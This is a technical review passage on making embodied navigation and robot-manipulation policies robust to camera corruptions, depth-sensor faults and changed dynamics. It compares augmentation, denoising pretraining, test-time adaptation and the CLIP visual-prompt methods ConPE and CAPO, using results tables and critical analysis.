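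Fei and colleagues moved the camera much further, up to twice its normal distance from the scene and by angles of 15° to 75° around it. They also sorted their test scenes into five difficulty levels according to how often four models succeeded. The levels depend on those four models, so different scenes may be difficult for a new one. *RoboSeed* similarly warns that its kinds of change differ in difficulty and that comparing their scores does not establish what causes the failures.

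A more useful result for each change would be a curve of success against the size of the change, like the one Tao and Huang measured for the camera. In their Meta-World tests, a Diffusion Policy trained on one view succeeded half as often as normal when the camera was rotated sideways by roughly 6°. Someone installing a robot could compare that angle with how accurately they can mount a camera, then do the same for the lighting, table height and step length. The most harmful change for that robot would be the one that reduces success most at its expected size, and it could be different for a robot at another site.

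## Training on varied conditions, extra sensors and adaptation after deployment

The most direct remedy for a fragile policy is to vary its training conditions. Data augmentation alters the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. Domain randomisation varies the simulator itself, so each episode may have different lamps, a different camera or a longer movement step. Of the two, only domain randomisation can prepare a policy for a longer step, because altering an image doesn't change where the agent ends up.

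### How variation changes what a policy learns

If the hue of every training image is random while the correct action stays the same, features that depend on hue predict the action poorly. Training then reduces their influence until the policy ignores hue. This suits a PointNav agent, since walls block its way whatever their colour. But it could harm an ObjectNav agent, because its 12 target types include basketballs, whose orange colour makes them easier to recognise.

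A policy can't ignore a factor that changes the correct action. With RobustNav's narrow field of view, an object 2.3 m away looks as large as one 1 m away in the normal view. If both views are equally common in training and the policy can't tell them apart, the distance estimate with the smallest average squared error is 1.65 m, which is wrong for both. If collisions are penalized more heavily than detours, the best policy is to turn away early, as if every such object were 1 m away. This is safe with either view but lengthens routes with the narrow one.

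A policy can avoid this compromise if it infers its current conditions, as AAP does by recording what each action has done so far. But the policy then needs a memory, and the conditions must last long enough for it to identify them.

### Random crops, shifts and colours in RobustNav

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a PointNav agent on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images. The table compares this agent with the ordinary agent and with the agents they trained further under each corruption to check that the task was still possible.

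| Images | Ordinary training | With augmentation | Further training with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.82% | 98.45% | – |
| Narrow field of view | 42.49% | 71.70% | 72.88% |
| Defocus blur | 75.89% | 81.26% | 97.18% |
| Cracked lens | 82.07% | 88.44% | 96.54% |
| Spatter | 33.58% | 23.93% | 91.81% |

With the narrow view, augmentation achieved 96% of the gain from further training, even though the agent had not practiced under that corruption. Its routes were less direct, with an SPL of 54.5 against 61.8. The gain probably came from random crops, which resemble a narrow view. Augmentation achieved only 44% of the possible gain with a cracked lens and 25% with defocus blur.

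Augmentation lowered success under spatter by almost 10 points. None of the three alterations covers part of the scene with blobs, which explains why the agent didn't improve but not why it got worse. Perhaps an agent used to strange colours is more likely to mistake a blob for furniture. The drop is too large to come from chance in the test episodes, but chance in training could explain part of it.

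### Pretraining an encoder to remove noise

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, apply variation before the policy starts to learn. They train an image encoder as follows:

1. An agent moves at random through the 60 training apartments and records 60,000 images.
2. A program makes a noisy copy of each image by adding an independent random error to every pixel. It then hides 75% of the patches in both versions.
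3. The encoder processes the remaining patches. From the noisy version, a second network, the decoder, has to reconstruct the whole clean image.
4. A penalty applies when the encoder's outputs for the two versions differ.

The training minimises

L = reconstruction error + 0.1 × ½ [KL(h ‖ h′) + KL(h′ ‖ h)]

Here h and h′ are the encoder's outputs for the clean and noisy versions, treated as probability distributions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Peng and colleagues then discard the decoder, freeze the encoder and train a PointNav policy on about 75 million images, as many as the RobustNav agent used.

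| Images | RobustNav agent | Pretraining with noise | Pretraining without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 89.3% | 8.6% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 81.3% | 10.1% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 92.8% | 67.4% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 83.1% | 49.0% |
| Narrow field of view | 42.5% | 54.4% | 31.6% |

Under spatter, an agent with the pretrained encoder succeeded almost as often as one trained further with rewards. The noise was essential, because an encoder that learned only to fill in hidden patches did worse than RobustNav's ordinary ResNet-18 under every corruption. Removing the penalty in step 4 also lowered success, to 78.2% under spatter and 57.8% under speckle noise.

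Peng and colleagues suggest that performance improved so much under spatter and speckle noise because these resemble the noise used in pretraining. The 17-point gain under defocus blur is therefore better evidence of general robustness, because blur removes detail while noise adds it. However, the method performs almost 5 points worse on normal images. The encoder also differs from RobustNav's in architecture and training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining method.

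More recently, Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested a spiking agent on the same seven visual corruptions, changing the network rather than its training images. In ObjectNav, the agent kept 40% of its normal success under corruption, compared with 27% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network did slightly better under only one corruption, the narrow field of view. The spiking agent also did better on normal images (34.1% against 31.1%) and needed less than a quarter of the computation per step. In PointNav, however, it took less direct routes on normal images, with an SPL of 72.9 against 82.1.

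Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the robustness to the firing threshold of the spiking units. They prove that a disturbance can't change which units fire if it is always smaller than the gap between each unit's total and its threshold. Severe corruption may well exceed that gap, so the proof doesn't establish what caused the gains.

### Learning without rewards after deployment

A deployed robot keeps collecting images, but usually nothing in its surroundings supplies a reward. Self-supervised adaptation uses an auxiliary task instead, one for which the robot can generate the correct answers itself. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a method from *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020), which works in four steps:

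1. Before deployment, the network gains a second output for the auxiliary task. Both outputs depend on the same encoder, and training improves both.
2. After deployment, the robot acts as usual, and a program compares the auxiliary output with the known answer.
3. Each error adjusts the encoder. The part of the network that chooses actions stays the same.
4. If the corruption damaged features that both outputs need, repairing them for the auxiliary task should also improve navigation.

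The fourth step is a hope, since nothing in the method checks whether navigation improves.

One auxiliary task is to infer the action that the agent took between two successive images:

L = ℓ(aₜ, g(e(oₜ), e(oₜ₊₁)))

The encoder e processes both images, g predicts the action, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the real action aₜ. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* points out that if the network were instead trained to predict the features of the next image, the encoder could solve the task trivially by making every feature zero.

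The other auxiliary task uses one image at a time. A program rotates it by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network has to identify the rotation.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave each agent the benchmark's usual 166,000 steps to adapt. These are the PointNav success rates:

| Images | No auxiliary task | Action prediction, before adapting | Action prediction, after adapting | Rotation prediction, before adapting | Rotation prediction, after adapting |
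|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.82% | 98.45% | 37.31% | 98.73% | 94.63% |
| Narrow field of view | 42.49% | 45.68% | 32.94% | 44.95% | 50.59% |
| Defocus blur | 75.89% | 83.35% | 40.95% | 32.21% | 79.16% |
| Cracked lens | 82.07% | 72.70% | 57.87% | 67.06% | 60.42% |
| Spatter | 33.58% | 20.38% | 14.19% | 23.48% | 61.06% |

Rotation prediction worked best under spatter, where the adapted agent's success rate was 27 points higher than the ordinary agent's, nearly half of the gain from further training with rewards. Under defocus blur, adaptation raised success by 47 points, but most of this undid the harm from including rotation prediction in the original training, leaving the adapted agent just 3 points better than the ordinary one. With a cracked lens, adaptation made the agent worse.

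Adapting by action prediction reduced success in every condition, including with normal images. That is a serious drawback for a robot that adapts automatically, because it may not be able to tell whether its camera is damaged. Even rotation prediction lowered success by 4 points when there was nothing to correct.

### Why the two auxiliary tasks may differ

Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't isolate the cause of these results, so the explanations here are interpretations.

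*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* reports that action prediction works best with continuous actions, possibly because it is too easy when there are only a few discrete ones. It may therefore be too easy for a PointNav agent, which has three movements. Turning shifts the image to one side and stepping forward enlarges it, so an encoder could distinguish the movements using coarse features and lose the furniture edges that the policy needs.

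This could explain why adaptation doesn't help, but a 61-point drop with normal images suggests that the encoder drifted. During adaptation, nothing keeps the encoder's features in the form that the policy learned to use, so small changes can accumulate over RobustNav's allowance of at least 550 episodes. In *Seeing Through Uncertainty*, Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues (2024) also found that updates from other adaptation methods accumulated over many episodes in the Habitat simulator and made the models collapse, so the team restored the original weights at the start of each episode.

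Collisions could make the drift worse. If the agent walks into a wall and doesn't move, the images before and after are nearly identical, so the attempted direction can't be inferred from them, but the resulting error still changes the encoder. Rotation prediction rarely has this problem because most images of a room show the floor below the walls, even with a few blobs on the lens. Resetting the encoder after each episode or leaving collisions out of the adaptation data could test these explanations.

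### Adapting without changing the weights

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues avoid this kind of drift with FEP-Nav, a PointNav method that keeps all the network's weights fixed after deployment. It relies on normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z inside the encoder:

normalised z = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training images, while γ and β are learned constants. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns a value of 3 into 1. If dim light halves the feature everywhere, that value drops to 1.5, and the layer turns it into −0.5. If the layer instead uses the dim image's own mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 1 again.

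FEP-Nav recalculates μ and σ from each new image. A decoder trained only on clean images then uses the corrected features to reconstruct what the camera should have recorded. The encoder processes this reconstruction with its original μ and σ, and the policy uses the result.

The table compares FEP-Nav with two baselines, the same agent without adaptation and DUA. DUA is an earlier method that updates μ and σ gradually over many images and has no decoder. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested all three in 14 unfamiliar Habitat scenes.

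| Images | No adaptation | DUA | FEP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Rain | 23% | 83% | 89% |
| Spatter | 71% | 93% | 96% |
| Low light | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Defocus blur | 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Half the images dark, at random | 91% | 76% | 97% |
| Average of normal images and all eight corruptions | 73% | 89% | 92% |

DUA did worse than no adaptation when the light kept going out, probably because its running averages mixed light and dark images and suited neither. FEP-Nav adjusted to each image separately, but DUA did better with blur, where FEP-Nav's decoder can't restore the missing detail. Most of FEP-Nav's benefit came from updating the statistics, which by itself gave an average success rate of 89%, compared with 75% for the decoder alone.

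Neither method reduced success on normal images, whereas both of RobustNav's auxiliary tasks did. But the two methods were tested with a different agent and simulator, and only on changes to the image.

### An undamaged depth sensor

A robot can also rely on a second sensor that the corruption doesn't affect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained agents with both a colour camera and a depth sensor, then corrupted only the colour image.

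| Colour image | PointNav, colour only | PointNav, with depth | ObjectNav, colour only | ObjectNav, with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% | 35.62% |
| Cracked lens | 82.07% | 95.72% | 7.21% | 24.29% |
| Speckle noise | 67.42% | 98.73% | 9.04% | 18.63% |
| Spatter | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% | 21.10% |

In PointNav, depth input removed almost all of the effect of spatter, more than any training or adaptation method did. The depth image shows obstacles, so the agent hardly needs colour. Depth helped less in ObjectNav because the agent still has to recognise its target. Under spatter, the ObjectNav agent lost about 41% of its normal successes with depth and 78% without it.

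These agents had perfect depth readings, which real sensors don't provide. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the depth version of Occupancy Anticipation, the map-building agent from the Habitat competition. In noise-free conditions, spatter on the colour image didn't harm its performance. Under the competition's rules, which add noise to the sensors and movements, severe spatter cut its success rate from 65.9% to 41.6%. Colour seems to matter more when the other information is unreliable, although the two tests used separately trained versions of the agent.

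### When the depth sensor fails

In NavTrust, Jiang and colleagues corrupt the depth image directly. They add random noise, delete readings as glass or shiny surfaces would, imitate echoes from light that bounces off several surfaces (multipath), or round distances to coarser steps. ETPNav follows written instructions, while the other three agents in this table search for objects.

| Agent | Normal | Random noise | Multipath |
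|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM was the most robust of the seven agents to damaged colour images and kept an average of 94% of its success rate under them, but random depth noise made it fail every time. A depth sensor can therefore protect an agent from a damaged camera but also introduce a new way to fail.

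The effect depends on how the agent uses depth. L3MVN and VLFM build maps from it, and false readings can fill a map with obstacles that don't exist. WMNav makes most of its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to place things in space. An agent can also rely heavily on depth and still tolerate noise. ETPNav chooses its possible next positions from depth alone, and random noise lowered its success rate by only 3 points. Missing readings affected it more, reducing its success rate to 37%.

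### Training for damaged images and damaged depth

Jiang and colleagues compared several remedies on ETPNav, all of which include training on the benchmark's own types of corruption. In teacher–student distillation, they first train a teacher with augmentation, then train a student on corrupted inputs to match the teacher's actions and internal features. Another remedy inserts adapters, which are small trainable networks, into a frozen encoder. The adapters start with no effect and gradually learn to correct the encoder's features.

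The table gives the average share of ETPNav's normal success rate that remained. Without any remedy, the share under depth corruptions was 62%.

| Remedy | Image corruptions | Depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption for each image | 89% | 67% |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 92% | 72% |
| The same, with more practice on the hardest types | 93% | 73% |
| One corruption per episode, at higher intensity | 94% | 75% |
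| Teacher–student distillation | 93% | 85% |
| Adapters | 33% | 89% |

Keeping one corruption for a whole episode worked slightly better than changing it with every image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that changing noise disrupts the map that ETPNav builds as it moves. A lasting corruption is also more like a dirty lens, and it gives an agent with memory time to identify the fault.

No remedy was best for both sensors. Adapters were the most effective for depth but did badly with colour images, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a poor match with the colour encoder. Distillation had the best balance between the two. Within these averages, results differed widely between faults. With one corruption per episode, the agent succeeded in 59% of episodes with random depth noise but only 25% with missing readings. Distillation reached 66% with missing readings.

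In a small test on a real robot, ETPNav needed 25 steps to reach its goal with normal images and 50 with dark, noisy ones. Augmentation reduced the 50 steps to 42, and it reduced the count from 52 to 46 when each image had a chance of being completely black. Uni-NaVid, which has no depth sensor, failed in both conditions without augmentation. These results agree with the simulations, but step counts from one route are not enough to estimate how often either agent would succeed.

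## Learned visual prompts on a frozen encoder: ConPE and CAPO

ConPE and CAPO are meant to make a CLIP encoder more robust while keeping its weights frozen. They add learned vectors, called visual prompts, to the encoder's input and train a policy on the resulting output. Choi and colleagues presented ConPE at NeurIPS 2023 and posted the paper publicly in December 2024. CAPO (2026) uses the same approach and adds training with language.

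### How a prompt changes the encoder's output

The version of CLIP in CAPO divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. It also adds a vector called the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. Each layer updates every vector with information from the others. The final state of the class token becomes the embedding, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the image.

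A visual prompt is a short series of extra vectors inserted among these. In CAPO, each prompt has eight vectors, or 6,144 learned numbers. The class token takes in information from the prompt as well as the patches, so a suitable prompt can make the embedding depend more on a worktop's shape and less on its colour. During training, the error passes back through CLIP and changes the prompt but not CLIP's weights.

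After training, each prompt is the same for every image, so it can't adjust when the room gets dark. Any such adjustment has to come from how the method combines several prompts.

### How ConPE learns one prompt per factor

Choi and colleagues learn a separate prompt for each domain factor from a small number of expert recordings. They choose pairs of images whose embeddings should match, then adjust the prompt to bring the embeddings closer together. A pair may be an image and an altered copy, two images in which the expert took the same action, or two images matched by their timestep in the recordings.

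The contrastive loss for one image, in the form that Zhang and colleagues give for CAPO, is

L = −log [ exp(z · z⁺) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ) ]

Here z is the image's embedding and z⁺ is the embedding of its match. The sum covers the match and the other images in the training batch. All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

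If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and 0.2 and 0.1 to two other images, the loss is 0.67. If training raises the first similarity to 1 and lowers the others to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.37. The other images are needed because the prompt could otherwise satisfy the objective by giving every image the same embedding.

The choice of pairs determines what the prompt learns to ignore. A darkened copy of an image shows the same worktop, so matching it to the original reduces the influence of brightness. Two images with the same expert action may show different parts of the kitchen, so matching them makes the embedding reflect the appropriate action rather than the scene's appearance.

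### Guided attention

Once the prompts are learned, the encoder processes each camera image once with every prompt. An attention module gives each resulting embedding a weight, and the policy receives the weighted sum. Choi and colleagues train the attention module and the policy together. They guide the attention with the cosine similarity between each prompted embedding and the embedding of the same image without a prompt.

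CAPO also combines a learned score with this similarity. In its formula, the weight of prompt k is

αₖ = exp(aₖ × cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ × cⱼ)

and the combined embedding, leaving out CAPO's text prompt for now, is

z = z₀ + Σₖ αₖ zₖ

Here aₖ is the learned score, cₖ is the cosine similarity, zₖ is the embedding with prompt k and z₀ is the embedding without a prompt.

For a small example, suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 512 and z₀ is (1, 0). There are two prompts, one for brightness and one for field of view:

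| | Brightness prompt | Field-of-view prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding zₖ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Learned score aₖ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity cₖ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight αₖ | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The combined embedding is (1, 0) + 0.60 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.40 × (0.8, 0.6), or (1.68, 0.72). With the learned scores alone, the weights would have been 0.73 and 0.27. Including the similarity shifts weight towards the prompt that changed the original embedding less.

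This only works when the learned scores are positive. If both were −1, the products would be −0.6 and −0.8, and the prompt with the lower similarity would get the larger weight. The formula allows negative scores, although training may not produce them.

The combined embedding also contains z₀ in full, so it keeps everything CLIP extracted from the image, including the effects of dim light or odd colours. The prompts can add more stable information, but the policy still has to learn to discount these effects.

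### ConPE's success rates

Choi and colleagues compare ConPE with EmbCLIP, which uses the frozen encoder without prompts, on the 4 source, 30 seen and 10 unseen domains described earlier:

| Task | Method | Source | Seen target | Unseen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | EmbCLIP | 89.3% | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| ObjectNav | ConPE | 96.3% | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| Reach | EmbCLIP | 100% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
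| Reach | ConPE | 100% | 88.7% | 86.7% |

In ObjectNav, ConPE leads by 20.7 percentage points in the unseen domains and by 7 in the source domains, where both policies trained. Its lead in the source domains accounts for about a third of its lead in the unseen ones. The rest comes from ConPE losing 16.6 points in the unseen domains while the other policy loses 30.3. Reach is a cleaner comparison because both policies always succeed in the source domains. In that task, ConPE loses only 13.3 points in the unseen domains.

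Choi and colleagues also tested ConPE on PointNav and Meta-World's reach-wall task. Their summary gives ConPE's smallest lead as 5.2 points in seen domains and 6.9 in unseen ones. The leads in ObjectNav and reach were larger, so these minimums must come from other tasks. A small lead would be unsurprising in PointNav, where the agent depends less on images because it has a position sensor.

ConPE can also improve an existing policy. In unseen domains, it raised success from 35.6% to 93.2% on door-open and from 16.8% to 73.7% on button-press. These gains of about 57 points are much larger than those in the main test, partly because the policies started with low success rates. Like ConPE's other Meta-World scores, these results don't separate the effects of visual and physical changes.

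Choi and colleagues also compare ConPE with four methods that learn their own image features:

- **CURL** matches an image with an altered copy of itself.
- **ATC** matches images that are close together in time.
- **ACO** matches images that led to the same action.
- **LUSR** separates features specific to one domain from features shared by all domains, and gives the policy only the shared ones.

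ConPE's pairs resemble those of CURL, ATC and ACO. It differs from them mainly in training small prompts while leaving the pretrained encoder unchanged.

### What CAPO adds

Zhang and colleagues use a different training objective for each kind of prompt:

| Objective | Domain factors | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | An image and a copy with that property changed |
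| Action | Field of view, turning angle, tilt angle, step size | Two images in which the expert took the same action, at different times and with different settings |
| Text | None | An image and the name of the object the expert was looking for |

The appearance objective uses the contrastive loss above, plus a penalty on the squared distance between the two embeddings. The action objective uses no non-matching images, because it is hard to decide which images should count as non-matching. An agent may turn left in one image and step forward in another even though the two look almost the same.

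The action objective instead uses BYOL, in which one copy of the network learns to predict a second copy's output for the matching image. The second copy doesn't learn from the error. At each update, each of its weights becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the first copy's value. This slow change makes both copies less likely to settle on the same output for every image.

Zhang and colleagues relate recordings from different domains by finding episodes with the same target and similar first images. To measure similarity, they list the kinds of object in each first image and calculate an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared kinds divided by the total length of the two lists. The threshold is 0.7, so lists of five and six kinds with four in common pass with a score of 8/11, or about 0.73.

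For the text objective, CLIP's text encoder embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a bowl". Training adjusts the text prompt to bring the image's embedding close to the phrase's embedding, even with random noise added to the image's embedding. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 512 numbers, so its typical length is about 2.3, compared with 1 for the image's embedding itself, but it has little effect in any one direction, including the direction of the phrase.

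The meaning of "bowl" doesn't change when the light or the camera does, so the text prompt bypasses the attention and always has a weight of 1. The full embedding is

z = z₀ + z_text + Σₖ αₖ zₖ

The text objective doesn't require the target to be visible. If the expert always passes the same cupboard on its way to the bowl, the prompt may learn to associate the cupboard with the word "bowl". This association would help in the one kitchen used for both training and testing, but it could mislead the agent in another. Testing CAPO in a new kitchen would show how much of the text prompt's benefit depends on such associations.

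With the prompts fixed, Zhang and colleagues train the attention module and a recurrent policy with PPO for three million steps. This is about 1% of the experience used to train RobustNav's ObjectNav agent, which had to learn to search unfamiliar apartments. CAPO has ten prompts, so each new image passes through CLIP eleven times, once with each prompt and once without a prompt.

### Whether CAPO improves on ConPE

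Zhang and colleagues reran ConPE and three of its baselines on ObjectNav. They also trained an ordinary PPO policy on a frozen CLIP encoder, which is close to EmbCLIP. These are the success rates with their reported spreads:

| Method | Source | Seen target | Unseen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 52.0 ± 1.9% | 15.5 ± 7.0% | 10.3 ± 4.5% |
| ACO | 79.1 ± 22.8% | 59.5 ± 17.1% | 42.6 ± 28.1% |
| ATC | 82.1 ± 8.1% | 70.4 ± 8.8% | 51.1 ± 11.2% |
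| PPO with frozen CLIP | 86.5 ± 5.9% | 77.7 ± 3.6% | 59.8 ± 8.1% |
| ConPE | 96.1 ± 2.3% | 83.3 ± 3.9% | 80.5 ± 6.2% |
| CAPO | 97.9 ± 1.2% | 90.9 ± 3.4% | 86.4 ± 5.7% |

The rerun reproduced ConPE's 20.7-point lead over a frozen encoder in the unseen domains. If the spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds, this lead is about 3.5 times its standard error. The rerun's success rates are within a point of the original ones in every target domain set, which is closer than expected given the spreads. The two studies may share code or domain settings, so the rerun may not be a fully independent check.

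The frozen encoder did better than all three methods that learn their own features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CURL's training on limited data erased useful knowledge from pretraining. ACO's results varied so much between runs that their average is a weak predictor of how one trained agent would perform.

CAPO's lead over ConPE is less certain. In the unseen domains, the reported ranges overlap (80.7% to 92.1% for CAPO and 74.3% to 86.7% for ConPE), and the difference of 5.9 points is about 1.2 times its standard error. Route efficiency (SPL) was also similar there, at 0.54 for CAPO and 0.52 for ConPE. In the seen domains, the lead is 7.6 points and the ranges don't overlap, but with three seeds per method, two equally good methods would differ by this much about 6% of the time.

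Zhang and colleagues then removed each objective in turn:

| Version | Source | Seen target | Unseen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPO | 97.9% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Without appearance objective | 92.1% | 84.5% | 81.2% |
| Without action objective | 89.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Without text objective | 87.4% | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| With text objective but no noise | 92.6% | 85.4% | 81.8% |

Removing the text objective hurt CAPO the most. Without it, CAPO's average was lower than ConPE's in all three sets of domains, so CAPO's other changes show no benefit over ConPE on their own. Removing the appearance objective had the least effect, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the other two objectives also using altered images.

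Without noise in its text objective, CAPO lost nearly all of its lead over ConPE, succeeding in 81.8% of episodes in the unseen domains compared with ConPE's 80.5%. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced success to 70.5%, and raising it to 0.5 reduced success to 65.6%. Keeping the noise but removing the text prompt gave 57.4%, slightly worse than a frozen encoder with no prompts.

These comparisons include the unseen test domains, and CAPO's standard noise level is the one that performed best on them. If Zhang and colleagues chose the level from these results, CAPO's score is slightly too favourable, because the test domains were also used for tuning. A fair comparison would require tuning both methods on separate domains and then testing them once on the unseen ones.

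The attention also improves CAPO's performance. CAPO did worse when every prompt had the same weight, when the weights came only from the learned scores, and when they came only from the cosine similarities. It worked best with prompts of eight vectors. Prompts of four were too short, and prompts of 24 overfitted the source domains.

Success rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of prompts from two to ten, then fell at twelve. They attribute the peak to the number of domain factors, which is also ten if each of three field-of-view ranges counts as one. But four of CAPO's ten prompts are for appearance, five for action and one for text, so only nine correspond to domain factors. The best number could instead depend on how many prompts the attention module can learn to combine in three million steps.

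### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much worse CAPO can do than an ideal policy with the best possible representation of the image in every domain. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as training data grows. The second depends on how closely a weighted mixture of the prompted embeddings can match the ideal representation, and on how strongly small errors in the representation affect the policy.

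This gives a reason to use a varied set of prompts, since more variety makes it easier to approximate the ideal representation. It doesn't predict a success rate, because the distance to that ideal is unknown. The second term also assumes the best weights for each domain, but CAPO has to calculate its weights from the image, which may not contain enough information to identify the domain.

### What a prompt can detect about movement

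An encoder that processes one image at a time can't detect a changed step size, even with prompts. The same image always produces the same prompted embeddings and attention weights, so the attention module can't give the step-size prompt more weight when the steps get longer.

The same is true of ConPE. Choi and colleagues use a definition of a domain that covers only what the agent observes. ConPE's prompts suit that definition, but not the changes in step size, wind and gravity in their tests.

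Training makes a step-size prompt even less suited to detecting step size. If the objective matches images from recordings with short and long steps, it trains the prompt to discard the difference. A policy needs this for hue, which never affects the right action. Discarding step size is often harmless too, because a navigation agent can use the next image to correct its course. But removing a constant error in an arm's movements requires information about the error, and a prompt that discards such information can't help.

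A single image does give clues to some movement settings. After one downward look, the horizon's position shows how far the camera tilted, though three looks of 10° give the same image as one of 30°. In a familiar kitchen, a view from a heading absent from training might suggest an unusual turning angle. These clues are ambiguous and depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Removing the action objective lowers performance in unseen domains by 8.2 points, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as evidence that the objective helps the agent adapt to changed movements. But the objective also trains the prompts for field of view, a visual change that can be detected from one image. Losing those prompts could account for some or all of the drop.

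Zhang and colleagues also plot the embeddings and find that those from different prompts form separate clusters. The prompts therefore change the encoder's output in different ways, but each prompt may not capture its own factor, because separate clusters would also appear if each prompt shifted every embedding by its own fixed amount.

A second plot shows the attention weights changing over time as the domain factors change. The attention module could be responding directly to brightness or field of view, but when step size changes, it could respond only to some other image feature that happened to change as well.

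### What CAPO's recurrent policy could add

CAPO's policy has another way to get the information needed to estimate how far the agent moved. At each step it receives the combined embedding, the target and the previous action, and a recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps.

Whether it learns to do so depends on its training. With just four source domains, the only dark one may also be the only one with short steps, so the policy can learn to treat darkness as a sign of short steps. It would then misjudge the step length in a bright domain with short steps. The prompts may weaken such shortcuts, but the unprompted embedding still contains the information they rely on.

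The AAP tests also suggest that memory may not be enough, because the EmbCLIP agent that did so badly in them was recurrent too. Zeng and colleagues blame its ordinary final layer, which has separate weights for each action. They suggest that such a layer has to learn every possible assignment of effects to actions separately. Five movement commands have 120 possible assignments (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

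CAPO has the same kind of final layer. This weakness may not matter in CAPO's tests, which are milder because a forward command still moves the agent forward and a left turn still turns it left. It could matter if a turn stopped working, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't compare CAPO with AAP.

An experimenter could measure the role of memory by changing only the step size and erasing the recurrent network's memory after every action. Erasing it would probably reduce success with normal steps too, because memory also helps an agent track where it has searched. If erasing it reduced success more with altered steps than with normal ones, the policy had probably been using its memory to adapt to the altered steps.

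Another option is to first collect a limited amount of data in the new domain. *In-Context Policy Adaptation via Cross-Domain Skill Diffusion* presents ICPAD, which does this in Meta-World. Its tests include changes in dynamics. Recordings of movements can reveal a physical change that no single image shows, but ICPAD needs this extra data and ConPE and CAPO do not.

### Limits of a frozen encoder

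A prompt can only change how CLIP processes an image, and CAPO's policy receives only the summary from the class token. *One Phase Is Enough*, a 2026 study of robot training in simulation, found such summaries from a frozen encoder insufficient for precise manipulation, so it keeps the encoder frozen but adds a small trainable module that collects information from the separate patches. ConPE's reach task allows a 5 cm error, so its high scores there don't show that prompts preserve enough detail for finer work.

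Freezing even a strong encoder can lower a policy's success rate. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two otherwise identical policies on the LIBERO manipulation tasks. Success averaged 97.0% when the pretrained DINOv2 encoder continued to learn and 77.2% when it stayed frozen. A network of the same general type that started from random weights reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only when the encoder could adapt to the task. These policies did not use visual prompts, which might recover part of the loss.

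The choice of encoder also matters. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested PPO-trained policies under increasing changes in the appearance of their surroundings. At the first level of change, success was 72% with frozen DINOv2 features, but at most 47% with frozen I-JEPA features and 35% with frozen MAE features. A policy that learned its own features reached 52%. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP throughout, so their results don't show whether the same prompts would help a weaker encoder more or a stronger one less.

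With both methods, the experimenter must also know in advance which factors will vary and collect expert recordings with different values of each. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it could mean refitting the camera or altering the motors for each set of recordings.

Choi and colleagues plan to add knowledge from language models to ConPE next, to help agents generalise in complex, changing environments. CAPO's text prompt is a limited step in that direction, since it contains only the names of 12 kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend CAPO to navigation from written instructions.

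Zhang and colleagues propose to keep updating the prompts after deployment to handle extreme changes that CAPO's prompts don't represent. Without rewards, those updates could make navigation worse, as adaptation sometimes did for RobustNav's agents. Prompts have far fewer parameters than a whole encoder, which may limit the damage, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested this.
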